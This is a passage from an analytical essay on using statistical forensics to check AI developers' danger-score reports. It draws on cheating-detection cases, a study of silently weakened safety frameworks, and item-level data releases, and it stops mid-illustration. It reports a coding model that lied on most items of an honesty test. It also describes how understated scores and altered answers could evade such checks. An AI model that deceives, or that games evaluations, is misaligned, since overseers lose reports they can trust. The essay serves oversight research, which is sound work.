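A company that expects to lose nothing by being caught won't be deterred, even if detection is certain. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The result was public, and xAI replied that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force. Similar conduct might now break the law, but a $1 million fine would be a small cost for a company that wanted to release a model on time.

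Scrutiny probably deters invented scores better than it deters weak elicitation. Inventing a score usually requires several people to know about it, leaves records that contradict the report, and rules out a good-faith defense. A team that puts too little effort into its prompts may leave nothing for an employee to report or an auditor to find, and may sincerely believe it did enough. Larger fines would do little about weak elicitation unless regulators or developers first specified how much effort a test requires.

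## What happened when statisticians exposed cheating in other fields

Researchers have used statistics to expose cheating by schoolteachers, a suspicious habit among stock dealers and errors in psychology papers. In all three cases, someone later measured an improvement. But detection always came with punishment, publicity or a new rule, so the improvement alone doesn't show that being watched changed anyone's behavior.

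### Teachers who altered answer sheets

In 1996 Chicago's school district began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms on a multiple-choice reading test. This gave teachers a stronger reason to alter their students' answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for such cheating in the answers of every student in grades 3 to 7 from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes.

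They combined two signals. The first was a large jump in a class's scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, because students can't keep a gain that came from someone else's pencil. They ranked every class's average gain from 0 to 1 and calculated

**score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²**

A class at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th percentile next year gets 0.95² + 0.90², or 1.71 out of a possible 2.

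The second signal was an odd pattern of answers, such as many students giving the same answers to a run of consecutive questions or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Strange answers and large swings in scores can each occur by chance. In most classes, the two were almost unrelated, but large swings suddenly became much more common among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt treated this excess as cheating and estimated that it occurred in 3.4–5.6% of classes each year, depending on the cutoffs. When they shuffled students into imaginary classes, the excess disappeared.

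Even with this much data, the method missed most moderate cheating. Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering real answer sheets. It detected 4% of cases when they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, and less than 60% when they corrected six answers for half the class.

In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of the district, invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for a retest, with district staff guarding the answer sheets. They couldn't yet know the next year's scores, so they relied on answer patterns and current gains. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classes, and the table shows those for reading. A typical student gains about 15 points in a year.

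| Type of class | Classes | Change on retest, points |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 39 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers, ordinary gains | 20 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | −6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 17 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading or math) | 24 | −2.3 |

The last two groups were controls. Students knew that the retest didn't count, so teachers could have blamed a fall in scores on lack of effort, but that should have lowered the control classes' scores just as much. Math results were similar, though less clear-cut. The best single predictor of a fall was students getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong, a pattern that a class's average score doesn't show.

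The district investigated the 29 classes with the largest falls. It fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper. Jacob and Levitt wrote in Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* that preliminary results for 2003 suggested cheating had declined. Levitt later estimated the decline at more than 30%.

A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Jacob and Levitt had estimated about 200 cheating classes a year, so a 30% fall would leave 140. If classes cheated independently, the standard error of the difference would be about 18 classes, less than a third of the 60-class fall. The real uncertainty is larger, because cheating clusters within schools and both figures are estimates.

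Removing the culprits can't explain much of the fall in cheating either. Even if all 29 investigated classes had stopped, cheating would have fallen by only about 15%. Deterrence may well explain the rest.

The effects of detection and punishment are harder to separate, but the district's earlier record helps. The district had already been retesting about 100 classes a year, but Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which it had disciplined anyone for cheating. Despite the retests, cheating rose in low-scoring classes after 1996. Checks that almost never led to punishment don't seem to have deterred many teachers, though the earlier retests were also worse at finding cheats.

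There was no comparison district, so tighter test security or some other change in 2003 could have contributed to the decline. Teachers could also have changed how they cheated after the news coverage, for example by altering fewer answers or giving students extra time. If Levitt used the same method to measure the decline, he would have missed this kind of cheating.

### Dealers who avoided odd eighths

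In the early 1990s, each dealer on the Nasdaq stock market posted a price for buying a stock and a higher price for selling it, both in eighths of a dollar. The spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, is a cost to investors and income for dealers. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $10⅛ or $10⅜. Avoiding odd eighths kept the spread at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. Trading activity and other usual influences on spreads didn't explain the pattern, which raised the question of whether dealers were tacitly colluding.

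Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that on 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly 50%. Dealers in Apple followed on the next trading day. Christie and colleagues found that virtually all dealers in Apple and Microsoft switched together.

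Dozens of competing dealers changed a habit overnight, which random variation doesn't explain. Formal sanctions, including a $925 million settlement with investors, came too late to have caused the change. The remaining explanations are publicity and the fear of what might follow it, which arrived on the same day and can't be separated. The Department of Justice attributed the change to both the bad publicity and the growing pressure from government investigations.

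However, the dramatic result covers only four stocks. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, cites four studies that found no such reaction in the other stocks with few odd eighths, or in a larger sample of 300. Benston's own analysis, of stocks that moved from Nasdaq to other exchanges, found no sign that the publicity had ended any collusion. A journal rejected Benston's paper, and researchers on both sides had worked for interested parties. The dealers' association, the NASD, had once hired Benston to review the original research, and Michael Barclay, one of the main researchers on the other side, was an expert witness for the investors who sued.

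Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, studied 67 stocks in which dealers started using odd eighths and 58 in which they stopped, often within a day. Bad press about avoiding odd eighths can't explain why dealers stopped using them in those 58 stocks. An appendix to a 1996 SEC report has a section on a meeting at the investment bank Bear Stearns and the "subsequent narrowings" of spreads, so pressure within the industry may also have contributed.

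Economists also disagreed about whether the original pattern showed collusion. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed it to preference trading. In this practice, brokers send orders to a favored dealer who matches the best available price, so a dealer who quotes a better price wins little extra business. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior academics, doubted that so many dealers could keep up an effective conspiracy.

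Investigators had evidence that the economists lacked. Benston doubts that collusion raised prices but acknowledges that investigators obtained recorded phone calls in which traders apparently asked rivals to set prices or berated them for narrowing a spread. Traders testified that the convention was based on tradition, and the SEC (1996) found that dealers who broke it were harassed. The Justice Department said that such a dealer might be told "You're spoiling it for everybody." The SEC concluded that the practice did not result from natural economic forces.

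According to the SEC, the NASD had known about the convention and the alleged intimidation since at least the summer of 1990 but had not taken appropriate action. As in Chicago, an organization with the power to act already had warning signs. The researchers made the problem public, which made it much harder to ignore.

Exposure may not have restored full competition. *Market Maker Quotation Behavior and Pretrade Transparency* (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003) found that Nasdaq dealers were more willing to use odd price steps and narrow the spread when they could do so anonymously. This suggests some dealers still worried about how their rivals would react.

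### Journals that checked every p-value

Psychology papers usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and a p-value. The first two determine the third, so a program called statcheck can automatically check whether they agree. Suppose a paper reports a t-statistic of 2.00 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.045. The correct two-sided p-value is 0.055, so the paper presents the result as significant when it is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

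*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016) applied the program to more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. About half of the papers with usable results contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained an error that may have changed whether a result was significant. Such errors were more common among results reported as significant. This could reflect a bias toward significant results, but researchers may simply check disappointing results more carefully.

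Nuijten and Wicherts then asked whether journals could reduce these errors by running statcheck during peer review. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline in Statistical-Reporting Inconsistencies* (2024) compared two journals that adopted it, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that did not. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and examined more than 7,000 articles containing over 147,000 statistics. Both ordinary inconsistencies and those that changed a result's statistical significance declined considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck.

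This is stronger evidence than the Chicago figures because it includes comparison journals. In 2016 one of the program's users publicly posted automated reports on about 50,000 psychology papers, which embarrassed some authors and annoyed others. That publicity reached authors in all four journals, so it can't easily explain why errors fell faster in two of them. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, given the number of statistics.

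But the study doesn't show that anyone became more careful. Authors may have submitted as many errors as before, and the journal caught them before publication. The only sanction was having to correct the paper, which an honest author would want to do anyway.

The two journals also chose to adopt the program, and journals that care about errors may have introduced other improvements at the same time. *Psychological Science*, for example, was also encouraging authors to share data and register studies in advance. And statcheck can read only results in a standard format, so an author who wanted to hide an error could report the result in another format. Nuijten and Wicherts would have missed such errors because they used statcheck to measure the outcome.

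### Raising the chance of an audit

Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) avoids most of these problems because it is a randomized experiment. It covered more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects. Officials in randomly chosen villages learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited. To measure how much money had gone missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labor should have cost, and compared that estimate with the village's reported spending.

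About 28% of the reported spending was missing in villages with the normal chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages where an audit was certain. Because the audits were randomized, publicity or some other reform is unlikely to have caused the difference, and the engineers' estimates didn't depend on what the auditors found. Olken also tested inviting more villagers to meetings about the project, which had little effect on average.

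Still, raising the chance of an audit 25-fold, to 100%, reduced the missing money by only about a third. Officials who are sure to be audited may still escape punishment, since an auditor may not find the theft or be able to prove it. Officials in the audited villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, perhaps because this was a safer way to profit from the project.

Nagin's review of crime research found that certainty deters more reliably than severity, and it also distinguishes between being caught and being punished. The best evidence concerns the chance of being caught, for example when police are visibly present where crimes are common. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), which reviews about 20 years of economic research, similarly finds considerable evidence that more police reduce crime, and much less that harsher sentences do.

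One study they discuss followed young offenders in Florida as they turned 18 and began to face adult courts. Expected sentences rose sharply, but offending fell by only about 2%. Harsher punishment can still deter, though. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners early, on the condition that anyone who reoffended would also serve the rest of the original sentence. The time remaining varied among prisoners for reasons largely outside their control. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009) found that each extra month of remaining sentence reduced the likelihood of reoffending by about 1.3%. On balance, raising the chance of being caught seems to deter more than Becker's model implies, as long as being caught leads to some real loss.

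### How AI reporting compares

The next table compares the conditions in the four cases with those facing someone who wants to check danger scores.

| Case | Data available | What the checker could see | Who could impose a loss | Did people know about the check beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago teachers | Over 40,000 classes | Every student's answers | The school district | Probably not |
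| Nasdaq dealers | Quotes for 100 stocks | Individual price quotes | Regulators, courts and investors | No |
| Psychology authors | Over 147,000 statistics | Three figures that must agree | Journal editors | They could have known |
| Indonesian officials | Over 600 projects | The finished roads | Government and villagers | Yes |
| AI developers | Ten or eleven reports a year from Anthropic | Mostly average scores | Regulators, courts, customers and investors | They can read the published methods |

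AI developers' self-reporting has some of the conditions that helped in the Nasdaq case. There are few major developers, journalists follow them closely, and a suspicious result points to a named company. Regulators can demand records, though OpenAI's alleged response to California's subpoenas suggests that getting useful records may take a long fight. A credible statistical accusation could therefore have consequences even if it proved nothing by itself, as when the odd-eighths study led investigators to the dealers' phone calls.

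Readers of model reports have much less data than Jacob and Levitt had, and it is less useful. Jacob and Levitt could look at individual answers and compare a suspicious class with thousands of others that had taken the same test. Readers of model reports usually have a few averages from tests that keep changing. In medicine, too, reviewers with access to raw data can check things they can't see in a summary.

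Outsiders can already run some checks like statcheck's on AI developers' reports. If a report says a model answered 33 questions once each, with every answer marked right or wrong, its score can be 16/33 (48.5%) or 17/33 (51.5%), but not 50%. This check doesn't require an estimate of the model's true ability. But it would mostly catch careless mistakes, and it fails if the developer averages several attempts or gives partial credit. It also would not detect weak elicitation, because the resulting scores would still be consistent with one another.

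The Chicago district could also order a retest whenever it liked, and everyone accepted that a student's score should stay about the same a few weeks later. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the nearest equivalent is a government body such as CAISI re-running a developer's tests on the same version of the model. The government body would be wise to use controls too, as Chicago did, by re-running some tests that nobody suspects. Independent scores on general benchmarks are often several points lower than developers' own for innocent reasons, so without controls an investigator could mistake an ordinary gap for bias.

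The Chicago teachers and Nasdaq dealers left clear traces partly because they didn't expect anyone to look for them. AI developers can anticipate such tests, because they employ many statisticians and their teams can read about a forensic test before deciding what to publish. Advance knowledge weakens tests that rely on people leaving a recognizable pattern more than it weakens a check like Olken's, which measured the road itself.

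Teachers had to hand in their students' answer sheets, dealers had to post prices in order to trade, and village officials couldn't hide their roads, so none of them could easily escape scrutiny by withholding evidence. An AI developer can often publish fewer numbers, or describe its thresholds more vaguely, and still release its model.

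## How twelve developers rewrote their safety frameworks

Safety frameworks set the thresholds that danger scores have to stay below, so vaguer wording in a framework makes every later model report harder to check. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, then checked what had changed between versions and whether the developers had disclosed the changes.

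The collection holds 43 framework files and nine related documents. Only seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. The main results come from twelve revisions by those seven.

### What Zhu counted

Zhu's study analyzes 710 commitments, statements in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly. A change to a commitment is "material" if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose or what happens as a result.

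For each material change, Zhu asked whether a reader who saw only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of the change. Some accounts identified the commitment and the direction of the change, while others mentioned only the general topic. For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence", so readers couldn't tell whether the interval had become longer or shorter.

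Such partial mentions count as identifying the change under the table's lenient reading but not under its strict one. The figures cover eight revisions and exclude xAI's four, because xAI published no account of them.

| Type of change | Not identified, strict reading | Not identified, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| All material changes | 252 of 392 (64%) | 118 of 392 (30%) |
| Weakened, removed or relocated commitments | 130 of 187 (70%) | 61 of 187 (33%) |
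| Strengthened commitments | 28 of 54 (52%) | 16 of 54 (30%) |

On the strict reading, developers were significantly less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one (p = 0.02). On the lenient reading, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74). Developers were about as likely to leave out a weakening as a strengthening, but they were more likely to mention only the general topic when they weakened a commitment.

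Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, about 250 changes strengthened the frameworks and 230 weakened them. Neither total measures importance, since one lost promise to pause can matter more than ten new promises to write reports. Anthropic's first framework committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safety procedures fell behind. In the next version, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" when it couldn't apply the required safeguards immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account.

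Longer explanations didn't necessarily help. Anthropic's account of its largest revision, in February 2026, ran to about 14,000 words but did not fully identify 58 of 86 material changes. A redline, which marks every edit in the text, works better. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the February 2026 one. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions and found that its redline showed all five material changes, while the accompanying written summaries missed two.

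### How reliable the coding is

A Claude model first coded the changes, and Zhu reviewed the difficult cases. Further runs of that model and two other Claude models then checked the results. No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who had written the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test.

The two other models' ratings mostly matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had become weaker. They matched less closely on whether the developer had announced the change. Agreement there was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether a mention was partial or full.

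The strict figure changed less than the lenient one after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases. It fell from 67% to 64%, while the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%. But counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the strict figure to 49%.

Claude was also grading its own developer, Anthropic, which made 165 of the 392 changes. The grades show no obvious favoritism, since Anthropic failed to fully identify 62% of its changes, close to the overall rate.

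### Google DeepMind's lost "2x"

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In February 2025, a model reached this threshold if it "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", according to AGORA's archived copy, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). Version 3.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, requires that the model "has been used" to substantially accelerate progress "from historical rates".

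An outsider could have tried to check whether the old threshold had been met by choosing a public measure of AI progress, calculating its average rate for 2020–2024 and seeing whether that rate had doubled. The new wording gives no size for the speed-up and no period to compare it with. It also drops the word "can", so it no longer covers a model that could speed up research by the required amount but that nobody has yet used that way.

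The old threshold was far from precise, since it named no measure of progress and gave "2x" only as an example. But its definition did specify the years 2020–2024. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that most need strict safeguards. That may be true of the framework as a whole, but it doesn't fit this change well.

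Other developers also dropped numerical thresholds. Anthropic had promised a full assessment of any model that was notably better on risk-related tests. It defined "notably better" as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It replaced this trigger with reports every three to six months. xAI removed its 50% limit on lying, which its 2025 coding model had exceeded. The June 2026 version of xAI's framework refers instead to criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable.

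### Why vague thresholds defeat forensic tests

If a developer reports only that a score is "below our threshold," outsiders can't tell how far below. Scores of 10% and 59% look the same if the threshold is 60%, so outsiders can't check whether results cluster just under it, and they can't pool the gaps between expected and reported scores.

Vagueness also weakens re-runs. Suppose a model can score 65% on a danger test whose threshold is 60%, but weak prompting lowers its score to 45%. An outsider then re-tests the model with proper prompting, and both sides use 200 questions.

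- If the developer published the 45%, the outsider has about a 98% chance of finding a statistically significant gap.
- If the developer published only "below our threshold" and the threshold is known, the outsider has to show that the true score is above 60%. The chance of that is about 42%.
- If the developer can raise the threshold to 70% afterwards, the outsider's 65% contradicts nothing.

Developers can also change a framework without changing its version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced this way. Most of the edits were trivial, but Meta narrowed its framework's scope by deleting "match or" from a phrase about models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

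### What a fixed threshold must contain

A threshold is fixed if outsiders can tell, without asking the developer, whether a result crosses it and what should happen next. A fixed threshold needs six parts, shown here with an invented virology test.

| Part | Example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 200 virology questions, answered by a model without safeguards | Whether a result is missing |
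| Version | Question set 2.1, with a stated prompt, tools and computing budget | Whether a score moved because the test changed, and whether the developer made the promised effort |
| Score | 60% correct | How far the result is from the threshold |
| Uncertainty rule | The model crosses if the top of its 95% interval reaches 60% | Whether a borderline result counts |
| Consequence | No release without a listed set of safeguards | Whether the developer kept its promise |
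| Date | Set on 1 March, before testing, for all models released that year | Whether the threshold came before the result |

The uncertainty rule can matter as much as the score. In this example, a model crosses the threshold if it gets at least 107 questions right, but without the rule it would need 120. A developer that hadn't specified the rule could see a result from 107 to 119 and then choose whether to count it as crossing the threshold.

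A numerical threshold isn't necessarily a good one. Magic, which builds coding models, tied a trigger in its framework to a 50% score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Outsiders could easily check that score, but it is only indirect evidence of danger.

### Why developers want flexibility

Developers have good reasons to keep their thresholds flexible. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its framework as "exploratory" and expected it to "evolve significantly" as the company learned more about risks and evaluations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers may update these policies for the same reason. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework adds that assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

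Fixed thresholds can turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's upper threshold for the Opus 4 trial was impossible to reach, and a rule against changing it would have preserved the mistake. Tests can also become so easy that they no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones.

A developer may also need to tighten a threshold quickly. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which flag a model before it becomes dangerous, and says it may adjust them if fast progress makes its safety margin inadequate. For AI research, it may base the alert on how much its own work is speeding up rather than on test scores. That could well be better evidence than a benchmark, but outsiders can't see it.

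Revision can also improve a framework. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in April 2026, strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. It also introduced lower thresholds that trigger action before a risk becomes severe. A member of the research group GovAI welcomed the lower thresholds in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but pointed out that the new threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differs from the old one only in saying "significant" instead of "severe" harm. The framework doesn't explain the difference.

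Most of these reasons justify changing a threshold between models, but not after seeing a model's results. A developer could fix its thresholds for a year, let changes apply only to later models, and report one release under both the old and new rules. It could still tighten a threshold at any time, since outsiders have little reason to suspect a change that works against the developer. If publishing a threshold would reveal something hazardous, the developer could commit to it by publishing a hash and show the details to an auditor.

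Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. California's SB 53 requires only a justification, and the EU's code of practice asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a general summary can satisfy either rule. A full list would let readers see whether a developer had weakened its framework without comparing two long documents, though it wouldn't prevent the weakening.

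### When silence is bad news

Economic theory suggests that developers shouldn't gain from being vague. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

Suppose developers' safety margins, meaning how far their danger scores fall below the threshold, are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody publishes, outsiders will assume each developer has the average margin of 50. Every developer with a larger margin then gains by publishing. The rest have an average margin of 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing.

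The argument assumes that publishing is free, that developers can't lie, and that outsiders know the results exist and draw the right conclusion from silence. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows what happens when outsiders don't know whether the results exist. If a developer has a usable result only half the time, silence might mean it has nothing to report. In the example above, developers with margins below 41 can hide among those without results. Outsiders will assume a margin of 41 for anyone who is silent, although those hiding a result have an average margin of only 21. If developers have a result 90% of the time, only those with margins below 24 can gain by hiding.

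Readers of model reports often can't tell why a score is missing. The developer may have skipped the test, considered it too easy, thought the result too hazardous to publish, or disliked the result. If the developer has published a list of the tests it will run, some of these explanations become less plausible, and a missing score is more suspicious.

People may also not be suspicious enough when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and decided whether to reveal it, and the other guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. In theory, the first player should reveal every number above 1, and the second should guess 1 when the number is hidden. But while players revealed high numbers, they often hid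 low ones, and many guessers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. If the guess after silence is 2.5, for example, a player with a 2 earns more by hiding it.

The same thing seems to happen outside the laboratory. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Brown, Camerer and Lovallo studied 1,303 films and found that withholding a film from critics before release raised US box office revenue by about 15%. Some moviegoers apparently didn't realize that studios tend to hide bad films. Specialists who study model reports may notice a missing danger score, but most customers probably won't.

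### How a stricter test can lead to vaguer reports

Even an honest developer may prefer a vague report if precise ones attract false accusations. The earlier test flags a developer when at least seven of eight results fall just below their thresholds, and a stricter version requires only six.

Suppose a flag costs a developer $10 million, whether or not it is deserved. A vague report can't be flagged, but it costs $1 million in lost trust. The table shows the expected cost of each choice, assuming any gain from bias is the same for both.

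| Test | Honest developer, precise report | Biased developer, precise report | Either developer, vague report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of eight | $0.35 million | $2.6 million | $1 million |
| Six of eight | $1.4 million | $5.5 million | $1 million |

Under the seven-of-eight rule, the honest developer publishes its scores and the biased one is vague, so outsiders could learn to treat vagueness as a warning sign, as Grossman and Milgrom predict. Under the stricter six-of-eight rule, both developers prefer to be vague, so outsiders can't use vagueness to tell them apart. The stricter rule would have caught 55% of biased developers if they had kept publishing, but outsiders now have no scores to apply it to.

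Making false alarms cheaper would fix this. If a quick, confidential audit cleared honest developers and cut the cost of a false alarm to $2 million, a precise report would cost them only about $0.3 million under the stricter rule. A law requiring precise scores would also work.

### Whether scrutiny has made AI developers vaguer

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest record of AI developers' openness. University researchers score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics from training data to policies for users. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was meant to encourage companies to share more.

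| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Contacted developers that submitted a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Not requested |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 74% |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 30% |

Scrutiny seems to have increased disclosure at first. For the second edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information, and the average company released new information on about 17 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) attributes improved transparency to the index and other efforts.

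The later fall is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter, and added companies that scored poorly. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six points on average, about a third of the overall drop. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and Mistral by 37. Mistral's main model had changed from one that anyone could download to a closed one, and the company didn't submit a report in 2025.

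Some companies did disclose less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs said it had trained a model on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 of Google's chips. A year later, it said a newer model had used "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google. The index still counted this less detailed answer as a disclosure.

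Wan and colleagues report several reasons why companies withhold information, none of which involves forensic tests. Anthropic's entry lists the information as proprietary for 27 indicators. Google cited trade secrets and the risk that detailed figures could help competitors or attackers reverse-engineer its models. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. One company declined to write a report because its team was too busy.

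What companies disclosed fits these explanations. They met 32% of the indicators on risks, compared with 15% on the properties of training data and 26% on computing power. If they were secretive mainly because they feared having their danger scores checked, they should have disclosed least about risks. However, the indicators changed too much to show on which subjects disclosure got worse, and fear of scrutiny may still have had some effect. Only four of the 13 companies published risk evaluations when they released their models, and Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose companies to lawsuits.

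Model reports have since improved in some ways and worsened in others. In 2026 Anthropic's cards gave computing budgets, numbers of attempts and human comparisons that would have been useful in 2025. But developers have removed some of the numbers from the frameworks behind such reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover subjects such as fairness and safety. Reuel and colleagues found that documentation for the median benchmark covered only 10.7% of their standard, but there is no earlier measurement to show whether this has changed.

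Legal scrutiny gives developers a more direct reason to be vague, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and a vague promise is harder to break. But Zhu's figures don't show that the law made frameworks weaker. In revisions completed before it took effect in January 2026, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72% in later revisions. Developers may have started preparing for the law earlier, and a dozen revisions are too few to rule out a modest effect.

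xAI's lost honesty limit is the most suggestive case, because the company dropped the number after critics had used it against the company. But xAI kept the limit in its December 2025 revision, four months after it released the coding model, and the wording that replaced it in June closely follows the EU's code of practice. Legal compliance is at least as likely an explanation as embarrassment.

Competition, security, cost and legal risk therefore explain most of the known changes better than forensic tests do. This is partly because outsiders have run very few such tests on danger scores, so developers have had little to react to. If testing becomes common, researchers could compare how an accused developer's publications change after the accusation with how its rivals' publications change over the same period.

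## Publishing the result of every test item

A developer can let others check an average score by publishing the model's response and mark on each question or task. It already has these results, because it needs them to calculate the average.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing the result of every test item should be the norm, and introduces an archive, OpenEval, as an example. OpenEval holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items from widely used benchmarks, an average of about 67 responses per item.

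### What one record holds

Each OpenEval record covers one item and lists the responses to it.

| Part of the record | Contents | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Item number, benchmark name and version | Whether items are missing or come from another version |
| Item | The original question and reference answers | Whether the question or the answer key is wrong |
| Test conditions | The model, its settings and tools, and the exact input it received | Whether two scores came from the same set-up |
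| Response | The model's answer | Whether the model refused, stopped early or used the wrong format |
| Scores | One or more marks and the scoring method | Whether the marks are right and add up to the published average |

Looking for missing items is often more useful than recomputing the average. Suppose a model correctly answers 50 of 100 questions testing for dangerous capabilities, and the developer drops ten of those 50. The score falls from 50% to 44% (40 out of 90). Outsiders can't detect the omission from the average alone, but they can detect it from the item numbers if they know which items the full test contained.

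Outsiders can also mark the responses again. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used two different rules to extract final answers from the same set of responses, which one model had given to school mathematics problems. One rule gave a score of 23.2% and the other gave 56.6%. A developer using a rule like the first could make a model look much weaker, intentionally or not.

Patterns of right and wrong answers can be suspicious too, as they were on the Chicago answer sheets. If someone altered a test of dangerous capabilities to lower the score, a capable model might appear to miss questions that most comparable models get right.

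For example, suppose a test has 100 questions, 30 of them easy enough that comparable models get each one right 95% of the time. A model answers 60 of the 100 correctly, and someone changes ten of those right answers, chosen at random, to wrong ones. An outsider who flags any model that misses at least five of the easy questions would flag an honest report 1.6% of the time and the altered one 84% of the time. A check based on the average score would catch a ten-point understatement only about half the time, even if the outsider knew the true average.

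This check requires other models' results on the same questions. OpenEval can supply these for public benchmarks, but outsiders rarely have them for private tests of dangerous capabilities. Anyone who knew about the check could also defeat it by altering only the answers to hard questions.

Strange patterns can also come from flaws in the test. OpenEval correlated models' scores on each item with their scores on the rest of the benchmark. For one item on a general knowledge test, the correlation was 0.84. For two others it was near zero or negative, so some of the stronger models did worse on them. Such questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. On another benchmark, which tests simple deductions about animals, the items fell into groups according to which animal was the right answer. Some models may have been favoring certain animals instead of reasoning.

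### Matching the items

Per-item results also make re-runs more sensitive, because outsiders can calculate how much of the chance variation cancels out when two parties use the same questions. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

**√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)**

- SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores.
- ρ is the correlation between the two sets of per-item marks. It is 0 if the marks are unrelated and 1 if they always agree.

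As an illustration, suppose that two runs on the same 198 questions each have an accuracy of about 85%:

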